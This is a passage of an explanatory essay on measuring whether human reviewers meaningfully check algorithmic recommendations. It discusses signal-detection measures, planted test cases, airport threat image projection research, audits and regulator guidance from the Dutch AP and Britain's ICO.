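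Here, review is substantive when discrimination is above zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, likewise defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. It warns that someone who simply complies with an accurate system will score well on any measure based on agreement.

Positive discrimination doesn't guarantee better decisions. Suppose reviewer C catches 40 of the 50 errors but also overrides 190 of the 950 right recommendations. His discrimination is 0.60, three times A's, yet he leaves 200 errors, compared with 50 if nobody had intervened. Even if all the recommendations were refusals, and the agency weighed wrong refusals as heavily as its 70 per cent threshold implies, C's overrides would do more harm than good. But if each override led to a second investigation instead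 of changing the outcome, C would be the most useful of the three, because the agency would look again at 230 files and find 40 of the 50 errors. The agency therefore needs to know how often a reviewer overrides right recommendations, how often he overrides wrong ones, and how often the system is wrong.

Psychologists go further and separate a reviewer's ability to spot errors from his general readiness to override, using a method called signal detection theory. If *c* is the share of wrong recommendations he overrides and *f* the share of right ones, his sensitivity is

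*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer with rates of 50 and 10 per cent has a discrimination of 0.40. If he became readier to override without getting any better at spotting errors, his rates might rise to 74 and 26 per cent. His discrimination would then be 0.48, but his sensitivity would still be about 1.28.

How ready a reviewer should be to override the AI depends on the system. According to the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice helps people who are less accurate than the AI and can hurt those who are more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that a system's design can change how much evidence people require even when their accuracy stays the same, and that expertise doesn't prevent this. If Tully's agency redesigned its screens, it might report the same accuracy as before even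 though its workers now required more proof before paying anyone.

Experiments that report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers often find differences that an average would hide. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items where a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. One form of help, called Top-2, made people much more accurate when the model was right but gave them no meaningful gain when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a fact-checking study, showed people the evidence an AI assistant had gathered but not its verdict. When the assistant was right, they were right 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent without this help, and when it was wrong, they did no worse than without it. This gives some support to showing Tully's worker the doctor's letter before, or instead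 of, the word "Refuse".

A comparison group of reviewers who work without AI can show which mistakes are due to the system. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns cases that courts decide by default because the defendant never responded. The researchers counted over-reliance only where people accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that reviewers without AI had judged correctly. The assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones.

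### Planting errors on purpose

To calculate discrimination, an agency has to know which recommendations were wrong, and in daily work it usually doesn't. It can instead use seeded errors, placing cases with known wrong recommendations in a reviewer's queue to see whether he catches them. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), suggests a similar method, recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also lists mystery shopping as an option.

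Tully's claim would make a good seeded test case. The agency could take a closed claim whose correct outcome is known from a full investigation, change the identifying details, leave the decisive letter under the attachments tab and display the wrong recommendation, "Refuse". The errors should resemble the ones the system really makes, and some should be hard to find. An obvious error, such as a claimant aged 140, would test only whether the worker was paying any attention. Two people should work out the right answer separately before anyone uses the case, because even experts get answer keys wrong, as the physicists who set problems for AI agents discovered.

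Each test case with a planted error also needs to be paired with one prepared the same way but with a correct recommendation. Otherwise, staff could learn to recognise test cases by some small oddity and override them without reading them. They would also have an incentive to override anything doubtful, and the agency could not measure the harm from overriding correct recommendations.

A small sample can show that a review isn't working. If a reviewer's catch rate is *p*, the chance of missing all of 30 seeded errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. A reviewer who catches none therefore has a catch rate of at most about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Thirty seeds are too few for ranking staff, though, because someone who caught 15 could have a true rate anywhere from about one-third to two-thirds. Narrowing that to within 10 points either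 way would take nearly 100 seeds.

If one claim in 50 were a seed, a worker who reviews 30 claims a day would need 50 working days to see 30 seeds. Fifty such workers would together see 30 in a single day. The agency could therefore quickly find out whether its staff as a whole read attachments, but it would need much longer to judge any one worker fairly.

The most serious ethical problem with seeding is that a worker may miss a false recommendation on a live claim, and a real person would then lose her benefit. An agency should never take that risk, and can easily avoid it by using invented or closed cases. The software must then stop any letter or payment and keep the test decisions out of the data used to retrain the system. A closed file may still contain someone's medical history, so invented details are better where they are convincing enough.

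Seeded test cases also take time from real claimants. If one case in 50 is a test and each takes 16 minutes, tests would use about ten minutes of each worker's day. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The AP warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm openly, and that how an organisation conducts and explains the monitoring can help prevent this. Using the first results only to fix screens and workloads would probably help.

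Some checks can't be tested with a file alone. For example, a conscientious worker who phoned an invented claimant would reach nobody unless the agency had an auditor ready to answer.

### What airports learned from test images

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Software inserts images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1 to 4 per cent of them, and records whether the screener spots the item. The general idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors by the psychologist Donald Broadbent.

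The test images measure screeners' performance and also give them more threats to find, which helps because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. A benefits worker who sees a wrong recommendation once every seven working days has the same difficulty, so seeded errors might improve his vigilance as well as measure it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest test of the measure itself. It analysed about 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. To find out how much luck affected the scores, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and compared them. Scores based on roughly 100 images per screener reached a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation reflected real differences between people. That level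 is adequate for comparing groups, but where a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average.

Scores on the test images also predicted performance against real objects. In covert tests, the airport sent people through with hidden weapons and imitation bombs, and screeners caught 79 per cent of them. Screeners whose test-image scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79 per cent pass rate to about 85 per cent. However, screeners did better on the test images than in the covert tests, so an agency shouldn't assume that staff who catch 90 per cent of seeded errors also catch 90 per cent of real ones.

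The measure became less useful as scores rose. By the last half-year, a screener had to see 189 images for the same 0.7 reliability, and more than half hadn't seen that many. Most screeners were scoring so highly that the test could hardly separate them. They may have become more skilled or got to know the images, but the data don't show which. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent. The earlier *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also called for a large and representative image library.

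Unrealistic images had only a small effect on how often screeners detected threats. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one in six images looked artificial. In one, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. The researchers showed 83 screeners 600 images, with and without the projected threat, and found that only one type of flaw, a threat lying at an odd angle to everything around it, made detection easier. They estimate that without that flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 per cent of the threats instead of 11.7.

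Buser and colleagues had the airport's catch rate but couldn't measure false alarms, the other half of the discrimination formula, because screeners reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. A benefits agency that included correct recommendations among its test cases could measure both. It should also run separate covert tests, as the airport does. Screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no projection is present, and a worker might similarly come to think of every suspicious file as a test.

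### Other measures and how people can game them

The time spent on each case limits what a reviewer could have done. Someone who decides 500 cases in a 7.5-hour day has an average of at most 54 seconds for each. If reading the attachments takes three minutes, they could have read them in at most 150 cases. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds left no time to open a file. The AP says no single length of time is ideal and suggests having staff go through the process several times to see how long it normally takes.

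A reviewer can meet a time target by leaving a file open while he does something else. Checking whether he takes longer over files with more evidence would be more informative. If a claim with six attachments takes him as long as a claim with none, he probably isn't reading the attachments.

An agency can also compare a reviewer's final decision with the judgement he recorded before seeing the system's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person's own judgement matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether he relied on it. If the reviewer's first answer matches the recommendation in 900 of 1,000 claims, only the other 100 can show whether he relied on the system. Among those, the agency can count how often he gave up a wrong answer for the system's right one, and how often he kept a right answer when the system was wrong.

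Evidence is mixed on whether workers make better decisions when they judge a claim before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, so an agency might do this on a random sample of claims to measure how substantive its reviews are, rather than to improve decisions. Workers could game the measurement by always entering "Refuse" first if that is the usual recommendation. The AP also suggests regularly giving staff a case to decide without the algorithm, which would be harder to game.

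Written reasons are easy to collect but can be faked. The ICO wants organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. But if workers must explain only their disagreements with the AI, the agency learns nothing about their approvals, which is where any missed errors would be. To avoid stock phrases, workers could name the piece of evidence that decided each case, whether they agree or disagree with the AI. An auditor can check an entry such as "doctor's letter, page 2" against the file.

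That check requires a record of what the worker had in front of him. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion on a forum hosted by the European Commission, Thokozile Phiri asks whether an organisation could show, six months later, what a clinician saw, what confidence score the system displayed, which version of the model produced it and whether the clinician could still have intervened. A participant points out in reply that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. In Tully's case, a good record would include the 82 per cent estimate, the 70 per cent threshold and the fact that nobody opened the attachments tab. A worker who knew about the record could open the tab without reading the attachments, so the record supports an audit but can't replace one.

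Audits of agreements are the most direct way to find missed errors in real claims. An independent panel makes a fresh decision on a random sample of the claims where staff agreed with the system. Suppose the panel checks all 10 of reviewer A's overrides and 200 of her 990 agreements, and finds that all the overrides were right but 8 of the agreements were wrong. That implies about 40 wrong agreements in total, so she caught 10 of about 50 errors, a catch rate of 20 per cent. With a sample this size, the true number of wrong agreements could be anywhere from about 20 to 76, which would put her catch rate between 12 and 33 per cent.

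Managers can spoil an audit of a worker's decisions by choosing which files the panel sees or by telling it what the worker decided. Managers should also report the results for refusals and approvals separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate is rejected with a click because of a low automated score. Averaging the results for both would make the review of rejected candidates look better than it was.

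According to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the ICO says in its draft guidance on Britain's new data law that a person must assess every decision and that occasional spot checks are not enough.

Successful appeals are easy to count but reveal only a few errors. If reviewer A left 40 wrong refusals in place and 5 per cent of those people appealed, the share Cigna expected, the agency would learn of only two. It could reduce that number further by making appeals harder. A reversal may also depend on evidence the claimant supplied later, in which case the reviewer might have done nothing wrong.

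Finally, an inspector should find out what happened to people who overrode the system. One way is to compare staff whose audited decisions were equally accurate but who disagreed with the system at different rates. If those who disagreed more have worse appraisals or more retraining, the agency is penalising disagreement, regardless of its official policy. Informal disapproval won't appear in personnel files, so the inspector also needs to ask staff about it confidentially.

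### When nobody knows the right answer

Unlike seeds, real claims often have no known answer, so the audit panel's own mistakes can badly distort the measured catch rate when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the panel checks them all but misjudges 5 per cent. It would correctly identify about 47 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but it would also mark about 47 of the 950 right ones as wrong. About half of the errors it reported would therefore be correct recommendations. A reviewer who caught every real error and left every correct recommendation alone would appear to have a catch rate of only about 50 per cent.

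The agency could reduce this problem by counting a recommendation as wrong only if two panels independently judge it wrong. If the panels' mistakes were unrelated, the number of correct recommendations counted as wrong would fall from about 47 to about 2, and both panels would still identify 45 of the 50 real errors. For decisions that depend on values, such as how much hardship justifies an exception, the panels may disagree because there is no single right answer. Discrimination is then a poor measure, and the agency could at most check whether reviewers considered the relevant facts.

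In other work, reviewers can check only some decisions against what happened later, usually the lenient ones. In bail, for example, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if it releases them. Tully's agency could therefore use later outcomes to judge overrides that favoured a claimant, but rarely overrides that went against one.

Random selection fills part of the gap. In a Dutch study of how government bodies choose people for checks, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, one organisation said it adds randomly chosen files to those its system selects, because staff who see only offenders start to think that people in general tend to break the rules. The practice is expensive, but it provides outcomes for people the system would have left alone. Tully's agency could similarly carry out full investigations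 of a random sample of its refusals.

Outcomes can also arrive too late. By the time the agency learns that a recommendation from two years ago was wrong, it may have replaced both the system and half the staff. With seeds and audits, it gets results while it can still act on them.

### What each side would accept as proof

The competing views predict different results from these measures, so each could win or lose at a particular agency.

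| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, skill and time make review real | Catch rates rise and stay up once staff have what they lacked | Well-supported staff catch no more than before |
| Reviewers can't reliably catch errors | Well-supported staff miss most realistic seeds | They catch most seeds and spoil few right recommendations |
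| Overrides often make decisions worse | Audited overrides do more harm than good | Audited overrides prevent more harm than they cause |
| Shared review weakens responsibility | People catch fewer seeds when they know a colleague is also checking | They catch as many as when they work alone |
| Disagreement costs staff too much | Staff privately identify errors that they then approve | Private and recorded judgements match |

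They would still disagree about how well a reviewer must perform. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: people may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that the combination does better than either alone. Reviewer A detects some errors and improves on the system, but she might have made fewer mistakes if she had decided the claims on her own. Someone who defends oversight as a safety net could accept her record, while Green would want evidence that the combination is worth having at all.

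### Who publishes the figures

Regulators have begun to ask for these measures, but figures are scarce. In 2019, the ICO said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The AP's draft guidance treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. The final guidance is dated 23 July 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). Neither the AP's draft nor the ICO's toolkit gives catch rates for any organisation.

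Most published results come from researchers, including those on the bail judges, the Allegheny hotline and the unnamed airport in Buser and colleagues' study. An agency could be the first to publish how often its reviewers catch seeded errors, how often they override correct recommendations, how often audits find errors in cases where they agreed with the recommendation, and the size of each sample, while keeping the seeded errors themselves secret.

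Regulators currently receive much cruder information. According to the AP's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the Dutch tax authority told the AP that it had more than 100 tools for selecting people or tax returns for attention. It reported that more than three-quarters of them involved human intervention and almost 15 per cent involved none, and it didn't know about a few. The AP replied that the tax authority must assess whether the intervention was meaningful, and gave it until 1 December 2025 to produce a plan.
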